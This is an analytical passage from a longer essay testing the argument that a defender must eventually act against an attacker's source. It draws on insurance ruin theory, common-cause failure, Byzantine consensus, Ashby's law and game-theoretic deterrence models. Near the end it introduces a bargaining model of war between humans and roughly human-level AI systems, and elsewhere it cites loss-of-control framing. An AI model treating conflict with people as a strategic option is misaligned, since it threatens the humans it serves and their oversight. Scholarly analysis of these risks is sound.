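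So Premise 3 holds for a fixed buffer against an attacker whose strength grows forever, but it needn't hold if the buffer grows too. A defender who can enlarge the margin by 5% a step can defend the target indefinitely without acting against the source, although the resources may have to come from further and further away, as with the fortresses around Arbital's button.

An attacker's strength may also rise at every step yet stay below a fixed limit. If it rises by 5% at one step, 2.5% at the next and 1.25% at the one after, with the increase halving each time, it levels off about 10% above where it began, and a margin of 5.6 is always enough. Local defence therefore fails only if the attacker's strength outgrows what the defender can add, and getting stronger at every step does not guarantee that.

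### Reserves against random losses

Many natural disturbances have no known maximum, so a defender can't calculate a margin that will always be enough. But a reserve can still make failure very unlikely. Insurers have studied this problem for over a century using what is now called the Cramér–Lundberg model. In the model, a fund receives money at a steady rate and pays for losses that arrive at random. Insurers use it to calculate the probability of ruin, meaning that the fund ever runs out.

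Suppose a repair fund for the storehouse receives \$15,000 a year. It suffers one loss a year on average, and the average loss is \$10,000. The fund has a positive average surplus, but several large losses close together could still empty it. Suppose also that the losses are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones become rarer at least exponentially fast. In *Approximations to ultimate ruin probabilities with a Wienner process perturbation* (2021), the standard bound for such losses, known as Lundberg's inequality, appears as

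$$\text{probability of ruin} \le e^{-Ru},$$

where $u$ is the starting reserve. The constant $R$, the adjustment coefficient, depends on the income and on the pattern of losses. If losses $Y$ arrive at an average rate $\nu$ and income at a rate $c$, then $R$ is the positive solution of

$$\nu\left(\mathbb{E}[e^{RY}] - 1\right) = cR.$$

With exponentially distributed losses, this fund has $R = 1/3$ for every \$10,000 of reserve. A reserve of about \$207,000 lowers the bound on the probability of ruin to one in a thousand, and doubling it to about \$414,000 lowers the bound to one in a million. Roughly, a run of bad luck has to use up the first half of the larger reserve, and then an equally unlikely run has to use up the second half, so the two probabilities multiply.

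The losses need not be completely independent for this to work. *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026) derives a similar exponent for claims that are linked over time, provided they are light-tailed.

Heavy-tailed losses, such as those that follow a Pareto distribution, are much more troublesome. Very large ones are rare, but not nearly as rare as an exponential law would make them. As *Computation of ruin probabilities for general discrete-time Markov models* (2013) points out, the average in the equation for $R$ is then infinite for every positive exponent, so there is no adjustment coefficient and no exponential bound. For a broad class of heavy-tailed losses, *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives the approximation for a large reserve,

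$$\text{probability of ruin} \approx \frac{\nu}{c-\nu\mu}\int_u^\infty P(Y>z)\,dz,$$

where $\mu$ is the average loss. The integral depends on how often a single loss exceeds the whole reserve, and by how much. The fund is most likely to fail because of one enormous loss, and not because of a long run of moderate ones.

Suppose the repair fund has the same income and the same average loss, but the chance that a loss exceeds $z$ (in units of \$10,000) is $(1+z/2)^{-3}$. A ruin probability of one in a thousand now requires a reserve of a little under \$1 million, and one in a million requires about \$28 million. The reserve grows about thirtyfold for the same improvement in safety that previously doubled it. If the operators estimate the tail from forty years of records, those records may well not include the losses that matter most.

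An attacker can make these calculations wrong without causing any single enormous loss. If he raises average losses to \$20,000 a year, the fund loses an average of \$5,000 a year and will certainly run out, whatever its size. A reserve of \$414,000 would last about eighty-three years, which may be long enough. An attacker with less money could wait for a run of natural losses and strike when the fund is nearly empty.

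If the adversary's total damage has a limit, though, the operators can cover it with a fixed addition to the reserve, whenever he strikes. Suppose he can never do more than \$100,000 of damage in total. The operators can add \$100,000 to the reserve and treat it as already gone. The rest of the fund then faces only the natural losses, so the earlier bound still applies.

### Spare parts that fail together

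If their faults were independent, three compressors would all be out on only one day in a million. But one flood could reach all three, or one technician could fit the same wrong part in each. Engineers call failures with a shared cause like this common-cause failures.

A simple way to account for it is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction $\beta$ of each part's failures come from events that disable the whole group. If $Q$ is the probability that one part has failed, the probability that all three have failed is approximately

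$$\left((1-\beta)Q\right)^3 + \beta Q.$$

With $Q = 0.01$ and $\beta = 5\%$, independent faults contribute less than one in a million, and common causes contribute $0.05 \times 0.01$, or five in ten thousand. The storehouse would lose all its cooling about once in five and a half years instead of once in 2,700 years. A fourth or a tenth compressor of the same kind would hardly help, because the common cause would disable it too.

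The 5% is illustrative but plausible. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a usual range of about 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher values where the parts share their environment, design or maintenance. American nuclear plants have done better than 5%. In *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (2021), Ma, Atwood and Schroeder report that 2.6% of failure events in groups of three parts disabled all three, based on data from 1980 to 1995. Estimates from later periods, some of which overlap, range from about 0.6% to 0.9%. Even at 0.6%, common causes would disable all three compressors about sixty times as often as independent faults would. Ma and colleagues caution that analysts must use judgement to decide which failures shared a cause.

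Using different kinds of parts helps, but they can still have a type of component in common. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a 1998 failure at Sequoyah, a plant in Tennessee. Some of its feedwater pumps had electric motors and others had steam turbines, so that they would not all depend on the same power source. But the packing, which seals a pump around its shaft, failed in both kinds.

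NRC lists operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance as the main things that can link failures. A saboteur could use the same list to choose a method. The value of $\beta$ comes from accidents, in which a common cause occurs only occasionally, but a saboteur can look for a common cause and trigger it on purpose by cutting a shared power line or bribing the one technician who services everything.

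If an adversary has a one-in-ten chance of exploiting a weakness that all three compressors share, he has the same chance of stopping them all. If the compressors were so different that he needed a separate method for each, with independent one-in-ten chances, his chance of stopping all three would be one in a thousand. Adding a different kind of compressor may therefore protect against him far better than adding another copy of the same one.

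### Machines that lie

Suppose several computers in different buildings have to agree on whether to start the generator. A crash fault makes a computer stop responding, while a Byzantine fault allows it to do anything, including sending "start" to one computer and "don't start" to another. The name "Byzantine" comes from a problem that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed about generals, some of them traitors, who have to agree on a plan by sending messengers.

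Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out how many machines it takes to reach agreement under each kind of fault. They assumed partial synchrony, in which messages eventually arrive within some time limit, but the machines don't know the limit or don't know when it will begin to hold. To tolerate $f$ faulty machines, a group needs

$$2f+1 \text{ machines for crash faults}, \qquad 3f+1 \text{ for Byzantine faults}.$$

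For ten faults, that means 21 machines or 31.

The difference comes from how many answers a machine can wait for. If ten machines out of 21 may have crashed, the others can't safely wait for more than eleven answers. Any two sets of eleven share at least one machine, which won't support two different decisions. If the ten may instead send false answers, one shared machine isn't enough, because it could support both decisions. With 31 machines, each decision needs 21 answers, and any two sets of 21 share at least eleven machines. At most ten of those eleven can send false answers, so at least one works correctly.

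A defender can therefore withstand even total malice, if it is confined to a limited number of machines, by adding only about half as many machines again, whatever lies the attackers invent and however well they coordinate. Bracha and Toueg found the same thresholds for protocols with no time limit on messages, if the protocols only have to finish with probability 1 instead of within a fixed time.

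The number of machines needed also depends on what the attacker can't tamper with. According to *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017), several systems need only $2f+1$ machines because they add trusted components, which brings the total for ten faulty machines back down to 21. For example, if the storehouse has three thermometers and a trustworthy display that always shows the middle reading, one faulty thermometer can't move the display outside the range of the two correct readings.

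Time limits can affect how many faults a group of machines tolerates more than whether those faults are malicious. Dwork and colleagues report that a group can tolerate any number of Byzantine faults if the machines know the time limits in advance and can sign messages with unforgeable signatures. Without time limits, no protocol can guarantee a decision within a fixed time if even one machine may crash. A defender might therefore gain more from a reliable network than from extra machines.

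These results assume that the attacker controls at most $f$ machines. If all 31 run the same software, a single flaw may give the attacker control of all of them, and the extra machines then add no protection. The theorem gives the number of machines needed to tolerate ten compromised ones, but the defender still needs a reason to believe that the attacker won't compromise eleven.

### Opponents who invent new moves

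A defender may have plenty of strength and spare parts and still lack the right response. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, made this precise in the 1950s with his law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose there are twelve kinds of sabotage, the operators have three responses, and under any one response each kind of sabotage leads to a different outcome. Then at most three kinds of sabotage can lead to the same outcome, one for each response, so the twelve kinds must lead to at least four outcomes. To guarantee the single outcome that the vaccines stay cold, the operators would need twelve responses.

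With variety measured on a logarithmic scale, the law becomes

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R,$$

where $V_O$ is the variety of outcomes, $V_D$ that of disturbances and $V_R$ that of the regulator's responses. In a later paper, Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, related the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much error a correction channel can remove from a message. A regulator, on this view, can cancel only as much disturbance as it can distinguish and answer.

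The number of responses a system has on paper can overstate the disturbances it can absorb. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a heater in a blizzard, which needs enough power for the cold and must also respond as fast as conditions change. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. Only the responses a system will actually use count toward its variety, so a guard who knows twelve procedures but always follows the same one has a variety of one.

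The operators can hope to complete their list of responses to natural disturbances, because nobody is inventing new ones. A saboteur who thinks of a thirteenth method adds to $V_D$, and the new method needn't be stronger than the old ones. Diluting the fuel takes less effort than cutting the power for six days, but neither a bigger tank nor a second generator protects against it. So a bound on an attacker's strength doesn't protect a defender whose responses cover only the attacks someone has already thought of.

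The law is less demanding than it looks, however, because it depends on how one counts. The example assumed that no response gave the same good outcome against two kinds of sabotage. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) notes that the law depends heavily on this assumption and applies to real cases only where it holds. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) objects that Ashby's law does not distinguish large-scale from fine-scale disturbances, although a single large-scale response can deal with a large disturbance without a detailed description of it.

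A defender facing an inventive opponent should prefer broad protections to a separate answer for each known attack. Thick insulation slows heat from any source. A second stock of vaccines in another town protects the supply against diluted fuel, a false sensor and methods that nobody has yet listed, provided that the same attack can't reach both sites. The operators can also reduce the opponent's options. A fence with one gate leaves fewer ways in, and the operators don't need to know which of the other entrances the opponent would have used.

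When broad protection is not enough, the defender has to learn. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a successful and efficient regulator must form models of its environment. When that environment includes a saboteur, a useful model has to represent what he knows, has tried and might try next. Such a model would help with source action, but also help the operators decide which door to reinforce.

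Stopping the saboteur would prevent all his future inventions, including those nobody else would have thought of, which no single lock can do. It would not stop the next saboteur. By Ashby's law, the defender needs enough responses to match the moves that arrive. How many arrive depends on the attacker, who may give up if inventing new methods takes more effort than they are worth to him.

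## Game models: attackers who respond to the defence

Publishing the odds of an earthquake doesn't make an earthquake any more or less likely. Publishing the odds of sabotage might, because the saboteur can read them. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods suited to earthquakes can therefore go badly wrong against people. They criticize probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for accidents at nuclear reactors and which the US Department of Homeland Security later used for terrorism. In its simplest form, an analyst multiplies three estimates:

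$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success, if attacked}) \times \text{loss from a success}.$$

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues had defended this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They held that expected loss is a useful first indicator of risk, and that experts can judge how likely an attack is partly from how hard it would be to carry out. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the person estimating them knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural hazards. On their view, a forecaster can give odds on an attack without knowing when it will come, as he can for a storm.

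Brown and Cox reply with the example of an attacker who has seen the experts' ranking of five attacks from most to least likely. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he picks the third. Whatever ranking the experts produce will therefore be wrong. If the attacker is instead unsure which attack would work and tries the one the experts think most likely to succeed, any ranking will turn out to be right, even a random one.

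### What the attacker may find out

Keeping the list secret does not remove the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A would succeed with probability 30% and attack B with probability 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, reducing the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's better choice, so under a conventional analysis the defender should prepare for B.

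But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance he learns that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he uses A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Preparing only for B now saves 540,000 lives on average, and preparing lightly for both saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but the defender wrongly assumed that the attacker would still be relying on them when he made his choice.

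Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox imagine a record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, so A seems the more urgent danger. The defender doesn't know that the attackers have elite and ordinary members. Elite members succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and ordinary members in 5% and 10%. Both groups succeeded more often with B, but the elite had nearly always used A. If the defender strengthens protection against A, the elite may move to B and succeed almost twice as often.

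Brown and Cox also claim that better-informed attackers can be less dangerous, but in their example the better-informed attacker succeeds more often. They reason that an attacker who could research both A and B would sometimes find that neither would work and stay at home. He would attack with probability 72%, but every attack would succeed, whereas an attacker who could research nothing would always try B and succeed only 60% of the time.

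Brown and Cox's dispute with Ezell and colleagues is narrower than it first appears. They acknowledge that the conventional advice would be correct if research could not change the attacker's preference for B, and that an analyst can model what the attacker might learn. When that is too uncertain, they recommend listing the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

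### Dividing a budget between sites

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) work out how the best use of a limited budget depends on whether chance or an opponent selects the site that is hit. They assume that each unit of spending at a site reduces the possible loss there by a fixed amount. A defender facing chance should concentrate the budget on the sites where spending has the greatest effect, while one facing an opponent should spread it to reduce the loss at the most vulnerable site.

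Suppose the vaccine operators have two storehouses, which would lose 100 and 60 if struck. The operators have 20 units to spend, and each unit reduces the loss by 4 at the first storehouse or by 3 at the second. A storm is equally likely to hit either one, so a unit saves 2 on average at the first and 1.5 at the second, and the operators should spend all 20 on the first.

| Spending on the two sites | Remaining losses | Average loss from a storm | Loss if an attacker chooses |
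|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 20 and 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 12.5 and 7.5, in proportion to the possible losses | 50 and 37.5 | 43.75 | 50 |
| 14.3 and 5.7, to equalize the losses | 42.9 and 42.9 | 42.9 | 42.9 |

The saboteur would ignore the well-protected first storehouse and inflict a loss of 60 at the second. If the operators equalize the losses, he gains nothing by choosing one storehouse over the other, and the average loss from a storm is only 2.9 higher than the minimum. In this example, dividing the money in proportion to the possible losses does worse than equalizing, both against the storm and against the saboteur, although it seems fair and Golany and colleagues note that it is common practice.

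The operators may not know which threat they face. If $q$ is the probability that a saboteur chooses the site, concentrating the money gives an average loss of $40 + 20q$, while equalizing gives 42.9 whatever the value of $q$. Equalizing is better once $q$ exceeds 1/7.

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, made the same comparison for 47 American urban areas. They used estimates of the property each area could lose to terrorism, and the \$675 million in federal security grants that those areas received in 2004. In one of their cases, a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to choose New York or Chicago, whatever the defences. A government that expected this attacker would spend about \$400 million on New York and the rest on Chicago, leaving an expected loss of \$7.5 million. A strategic attacker would respond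 by hitting undefended San Francisco, causing a loss of \$57 million. If the government instead spread the money over six areas to equalize their losses, it would lose about \$21 million to either attacker.

Spreading the money is therefore better in this case unless the government is at least 73% sure that the attacker is non-strategic. This threshold was the lowest in Shan and Zhuang's twelve main cases, and in several it was 97% or higher. When they varied the budget, it stayed above 58%, although they mention that it can fall below 50% in extreme cases. So a defender who is unsure whether the attacker is strategic usually loses less by assuming that the attacker is.

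The same contrast appears when a target is protected by layers of barriers. *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems* finds that a defender should spend more on the outer layers against threats that occur by chance, but against a strategic attacker should divide the money within each layer so that no part of that layer is the obvious place to attack. The paper applies its model to schools, using data on shootings.

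### Protection that several sites share

A defender can also buy protection that covers every site. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, considers four settings. In the first, the sites are independent, so spending on one does not protect the others. In the second, the defender can also spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites if they succeed. The third combines a strategic threat with a natural one, such as bioterrorism and ordinary outbreaks of disease. In the fourth, the defender is unsure which targets the attackers prefer.

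Border defence would change the best allocation for the two storehouses. Suppose the operators can also pay for a patrol on the only road to both, and each unit spent on it reduces the possible loss at each storehouse by 2. They should spend ten units on the first storehouse, which lowers its possible loss to 60, and ten on the patrol. An attacker could then inflict a loss of 40 at either site, compared with 42.9 without the patrol.

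Shared protection is more valuable when there are more sites. Suppose ten identical sites each need a third of a unit of separate protection to reduce their loss by 1. Reducing the worst loss by 1 then takes three and a third units, because the attacker will choose any site left unprotected. A patrol covering all ten would be more effective if each unit of patrol reduced every site's loss by more than 0.3.

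Some of Powell's shared options act on the attackers themselves, but others, such as a border patrol or a screening checkpoint, still work by local absorption. Needing to protect many places at once therefore doesn't always lead to source action, even when guarding each one separately would be hopeless.

### An attacker who chooses his effort

In the models so far, the attacker chooses where to strike but has no reason not to attack. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) let the attacker choose how much effort to put into an attack. In the main version of their model, the defender moves first by investing an amount $d$ in protection. The attacker observes this and chooses an effort $a \ge 0$. Each tries to maximise their own expected utility and knows what the other wants. The defender can also spend money on protection against natural disasters, which does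 not affect the attack.

In their leading example, the probability that the attack succeeds is

$$P(a,d) = \frac{a}{10\,(a+d+c)},$$

where $c$ is the site's inherent security, meaning how hard it is to attack before anyone spends money on it. No effort means no chance of success. More effort helps, but by less and less, and even unlimited effort can't raise the chance above 10%. More defence reduces the chance, also with diminishing effect.

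If success is worth $u$ to the attacker and each unit of effort costs him 1, he chooses $a$ to maximize $uP(a,d) - a$. He should keep adding effort until one more unit raises his expected gain by exactly 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{u}{10}(d+c)} - (d+c),$$

or zero if this is negative. Putting that effort back into the first formula gives his chance of success after he has responded to the defence:

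$$P = \frac{1}{10}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{10(d+c)}{u}}\right).$$

With an inherent security of 1 and an attack worth 500, the results are as follows.

| Defence | Attacker's effort | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 11.3 | 6.5% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% |
| 25 | 10.1 | 2.8% |
| 40 | 4.3 | 0.9% |
| 49 or more | 0 | 0 |

The attacker does escalate at first. Against an undefended site, an effort of 6.1 already takes him close to the 10% ceiling, so trying harder would gain him little. When the site has some protection, extra effort makes more difference, and he doubles his effort as the defence rises to 11.5. Beyond that point extra effort achieves too little, so he gradually reduces his effort and gives up when the defence reaches 49.

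The attacker's chance of success falls from each row of the table to the next, even where his effort rises. Escalation makes the defence less effective but does not cancel its effect. A defender who assumed the effort would stay at 6.1 would expect a defence of 11.5 to reduce the chance of success to 3.3%, but the true figure is 5%. Someone who measured only the attacker's effort would see it double after the fence went up and might conclude that the fence had made matters worse.

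Whether the attacker escalates depends on how much he values the target. In this example, a site with inherent security $c$ never attracts him if success is worth $10c$ or less to him. If it is worth between $10c$ and $40c$, any added defence makes him try less. If it is worth more than $40c$, he responds to the first additions by trying harder. Premise 2 of the argument for an expanding defender, that adversaries adapt and escalate, is therefore partly right here, because the attacker always adapts but escalates only when success is worth enough to him and the defence is still weak.

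### Letting the attacker see the defence

Deterrence in this model depends on the attacker seeing the defence before he acts. Suppose he would gain only 25 from a successful attack, while the defender would lose 500. A visible defence of 1.5 then deters him completely, and the defender's total loss is 1.5.

If neither side can see what the other is doing, a defender who expected no attack would spend nothing, and the attacker would then have a reason to attack. The two settle at a defence of about 1.27 and a small effort by the attacker, who succeeds about once in 210 tries. The defender's total cost, including expected damage, is about 3.6, more than twice that of the visible defence. Zhuang and Bier conclude that defenders should generally advertise their investments.

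Showing an attacker a strong fence is different from giving him a list of weak spots, so this advice doesn't necessarily conflict with Brown and Cox's warning about attackers who read the defender's plans. But sometimes a defender can't show strength without also revealing weak spots. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, describes this dilemma for a defender who alone knows which sites are vulnerable. Extra guards protect the weakest site, but the attacker may infer from their arrival that it is weak.

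In Zhuang and Bier's model, the attacker knows the success formula and the defender's losses, and the defender knows exactly what the attack is worth to the attacker. They admit that these assumptions are limiting but don't expect reasonable changes to them to alter the results much. In *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (2006), Brown, Carlyle and colleagues assume, to be prudent, that terrorists have all the information they need and will use it to do the most damage they can. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it may overstate what a real attacker knows.

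A defender can also treat the attacker's beliefs and values as uncertain. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua call the assumption of shared knowledge unrealistic because each side tries to conceal information from the other. In their model, the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible values and beliefs, works out the attacker's best attack in each case, and derives a probability for each attack.

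In one example from Rios and Rios Insua, a defender decides whether to put undercover marshals on aircraft. An attempted hijacking has a 10% chance of success with marshals aboard and an 80% chance without them. Given the values they assume for the defender, including the cost of marshals, the marshals are worthwhile if the chance of an attempt exceeds about 31%. That chance depends partly on whether the hijackers expect marshals, which depends on what they think the defender expects of them. Rios and Rios Insua follow this reasoning until the defender has no more information to add, then assign a deliberately vague probability and test how much the answer depends on it. The approach keeps the probabilities that Ezell and colleagues wanted, but derives them from the attacker's decision, as Brown and Cox wanted.

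### If protection has a ceiling

Zhuang and Bier point out that their deterrence result depends on a key assumption, that the chance of success for an attack of any given effort goes to zero as defence increases. In practice, the defender may run out of ways to add protection before the chance gets low enough to deter the attacker. Suppose that all the available locks, guards and fences together can add only 9 units of defence to the site in the table. The attacker will then put in an effort of 12.4, close to his maximum, and succeed 5.5% of the time. The defender has made him work much harder and removed about a third of the risk, but cannot add enough defence to make him give up.

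The ceiling may also apply only to some methods of attack. If all the money went into the fence, a saboteur who tampers with a temperature sensor still has his original 8.6% chance of success, and only broader protection would reduce it.

A ceiling supports Premise 3, that local defences eventually fail, because it stops the defence from growing. The defence can then fail even if the attacker gets no stronger.

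### If the attack becomes more worthwhile

The attacker's stake is also fixed in the model. The value of 500 represents what success is worth to him compared with the cost of a unit of effort, so it doubles if the prize doubles or if a new tool halves the cost of attacking. The defence needed to keep him away is

$$d = \frac{u}{10} - c,$$

which rises from 49 to 99 when $u$ rises from 500 to 1,000. A defender who stayed at 49 would face an effort of 20.7 and a success rate of 2.9%, where previously there had been no attack at all. If $u$ kept growing, the defence would have to grow at almost the same rate to go on deterring him.

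Defence may make the target more attractive, for instance if breaking into a famous fortress brings prestige. If every unit of defence adds 10 to the value of success, no amount of defence will deter this attacker, though it will still reduce his chance of success.

Other models allow the attacker's capacity to change. In *Two-Stage Invest–Defend Game*, the attacker and defender both invest in their capabilities at the target sites before they attack and defend. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* treats terrorist capacity as a stock that changes over time, using mathematics first developed for pollutants that accumulate. An attack that is not worth making this year may therefore become worthwhile after years of recruitment or investment. A defender who only calculates how much protection is enough today could have too little later.

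### If the defender can't afford it

Complete deterrence can also be possible but too expensive. Suppose a successful attack is worth 500 to the attacker and costs the defender the same amount, and each unit of defence costs 1. With no defence, the expected damage is about 43. Buying 11.5 units of defence reduces the expected damage to 25, for a total cost of 36.5. Complete deterrence costs 49, which is more than the expected damage with no defence.

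The cheapest policy in this case is a defence of 11.5, which is also the level at which the attacker tries hardest. The defender accepts a 5% chance of a successful attack because reducing it further would cost more than it saved. In general, the formulas imply that complete deterrence is the cheapest policy only if a successful attack would cost the defender at least twice as much as it is worth to the attacker, with each side measuring value in units of its own spending or effort. So regular attacks don't necessarily mean that the defender has made a mistake or that local defence has failed.

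Deterrence is harder when there are several targets. Keeping attackers away from ten sites like the one in the table would take 490 units of defence, and an attacker with limited resources can move to whichever site the defender leaves out. Zhuang and Bier show how this affects the defender's choices. In one example, the cost of effort rises with the square of each side's total effort, which constrains both sides much as a limited budget would. A defender with a single site devotes one unit to protecting it from attack and none to protecting it from natural disasters. When the example adds a second site worth thirty times as much to the attacker, the attacker puts all their effort into that one. The defender responds by devoting 0.5 units to protecting the second site from attack and 0.4 to protecting the first from natural disasters.

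A lower total is the right response here because the first site no longer needs a guard. Zhuang and Bier infer that hardening large numbers of targets is often poor value, and that governments should consider spending more on protection against natural disasters and on measures that help in every kind of emergency. They don't have the same doubts about intelligence or border security, which protect many sites at once.

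Zhuang and Bier suggest that future models could give the defender options besides hardening targets or increasing the budget, such as deceiving the attacker about which targets are valuable, making attacks more costly, or striking first. They also consider paying the attacker to stop. Other people might then pose as attackers to claim the money, so the defender could require claimants to hand over weapons before being paid.

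## Game models: when acting against the source beats defending

In Zhuang and Bier's model, the defender can spend more on protection or accept some risk, but cannot act against the attacker. Premise 4 of the argument for an expanding defender is that acting against the attacker eventually protects the target better. Testing that premise means comparing the cost of defending for as long as the threat lasts with the cost of trying to end it.

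### A simple cost test

The figures in this test are only an illustration. A defender pays 1 unit for protection at the end of the first year, and the yearly bill then grows at a rate $g$ as the attacker gets stronger. The defender discounts future spending at 5% a year, so a payment of 1.05 next year counts the same as a payment of 1 today. If $g$ is below 5%, the present value of the whole bill is

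$$B = \frac{1}{0.05-g}.$$

The defender could instead strike at the source, which costs 30 and ends the threat with probability 0.8. If the strike fails, the defender keeps paying for protection as before, so the expected total cost is $30 + 0.2B$.

| Yearly growth of the defence bill | Cost of defending forever | Expected cost of striking now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 34 |
| 2% | 33.3 | 36.7 |
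| 4% | 100 | 50 |
| 5% | No limit | No limit |

The strike is worthwhile only if the threat grows by more than about 2.3% a year. At 4% a year, the strike halves the cost of the threat.

At 5%, growth cancels out discounting, so each year adds the same amount to the cost of defending and the total has no limit. The expected cost of striking has no limit either, because one strike in five fails. The two costs can still be compared over any fixed period, and striking is cheaper if the threat would otherwise last forty years or more.

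Now suppose that the strike makes other people hostile, and that defending against them costs a fraction $h$ of the original bill. The strike then saves money only if

$$30 < (0.8 - h)\,B.$$

With 4% growth, the saving disappears when $h$ reaches one half, and above that the defender does better to leave the attacker alone. If $h$ is 0.8 or more, the strike never saves anything, however fast the bill grows. A strike that creates as much hostility as it removes doesn't reduce the threat, and the defender still has to pay for it. So a threat that escalates without limit isn't enough to establish Premise 4.

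Even when a strike costs less than defending forever, striking later may be better than striking now. With 4% growth, striking now costs 50 on average, while defending for a year and then striking costs 49.3. Early on, postponing the strike saves more than the extra year of protection costs. If the strike's cost and chance of success stayed the same, the best plan would be to wait about seventeen years, for an expected total cost of about 45. But if the chance of success were going to fall from 80% to 79% by next year, striking now would be better than waiting a year, so the urgency comes from the falling chance of success and not from the size of the threat alone.

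### New recruits and shared benefits

In 2004, Peter Rosendorff and Todd Sandler, who study terrorism with economic models, named the problem of backlash the proactive response dilemma. In their model, a government decides how hard to go after a terrorist group. A harder campaign does the group more damage, but it can also create grievances that bring in recruits. The group then chooses between ordinary and spectacular attacks, so a campaign that is too vigorous may help bring about the kind of attack it was supposed to prevent.

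A defender has to decide how hard to strike as well as whether to strike. In the test, the bill is 100 and the strike costs 30. A narrower operation might cost 15 and work with probability 0.6. Without backlash, the larger strike is better, with an expected total of 50 against 55 for the narrower one. If backlash adds half the original bill after the larger strike and a tenth after the narrower one, the totals become 100 and 65. A defender who ignored the backlash would choose the larger strike, and the expected total would be the same as the original bill.

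In 2006, Sandler and Kevin Siqueira modeled several countries that face the same terrorists. Hardening targets at home, which they call deterrence, can send the terrorists elsewhere, so a country that cares only about damage at home tends to do too much of it. Weakening the terrorist group protects every country it might have attacked, but the country that acts bears the cost, so countries usually do too little.

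Suppose three storehouses with different owners face the same saboteur, and each owner expects to spend 20 on defence. A strike against the saboteur would cost 30 and save each owner 16 on average. Together they would save 48, but no owner would pay for the strike alone, and each would prefer that someone else did. Step 5 of the argument, that the defender will act at the source, therefore fails here, even though all the owners are rational and a strike would be the cheapest solution for the group.

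### Fear of being struck first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a reason to strike that doesn't depend on the cost of years of defence. A householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or is afraid of him. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

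Give each man a payoff of 10 if nobody shoots, 8 if he shoots and the other doesn't, 3 if both shoot, and 0 if only the other does. Neither wants to shoot a peaceful opponent, since 8 is less than 10. If $q$ is the probability that the other man shoots, then shooting is better when

$$3q + 8(1-q) > 10(1-q),$$

which is true if $q$ is above 40%. Games of this kind, in which each side prefers peace but wants to fight if the other will, are called stag hunts or assurance games.

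A small danger can grow as each side thinks about the other's reaction. Suppose each side picks a guard at random from ten people. One is reckless and will shoot whatever happens. Another will shoot if he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of being shot at, another at 20%, and so on up to 90%, and everybody knows this. The reckless guard creates a 10% danger, which is enough to make the most nervous of the others shoot. That raises the danger to 20%, which is enough for the next, and so on until all ten will shoot. But if the most nervous one would shoot only at 15% or more, only the reckless guard would shoot.

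This is pre-emption, because each man acts against an attack he believes is imminent. Local protection can remove the motive to shoot first. Suppose the householder and the burglar both wear armour good enough that being shot at first leaves a man no worse off than a gunfight would. Shooting then gains him nothing if the other man shoots, and still leaves him 2 worse off if the other man doesn't. Nuclear strategists have used the same reasoning to argue for missiles that can survive a first strike. A defender who can withstand a first attack has less need to act at the source and frightens the other side less. However, few wars seem to have begun through pre-emption.

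### Promises that a stronger opponent would break

Prevention works differently, because the opponent may have no plan to attack today. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained why two rational sides might fail in that situation to make a deal that both would prefer to war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies Fearon's bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human abilities.

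In the model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would destroy part of it. If each has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20%, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Any split that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war. This leaves them 0.2 to bargain over, which is the amount war would destroy.

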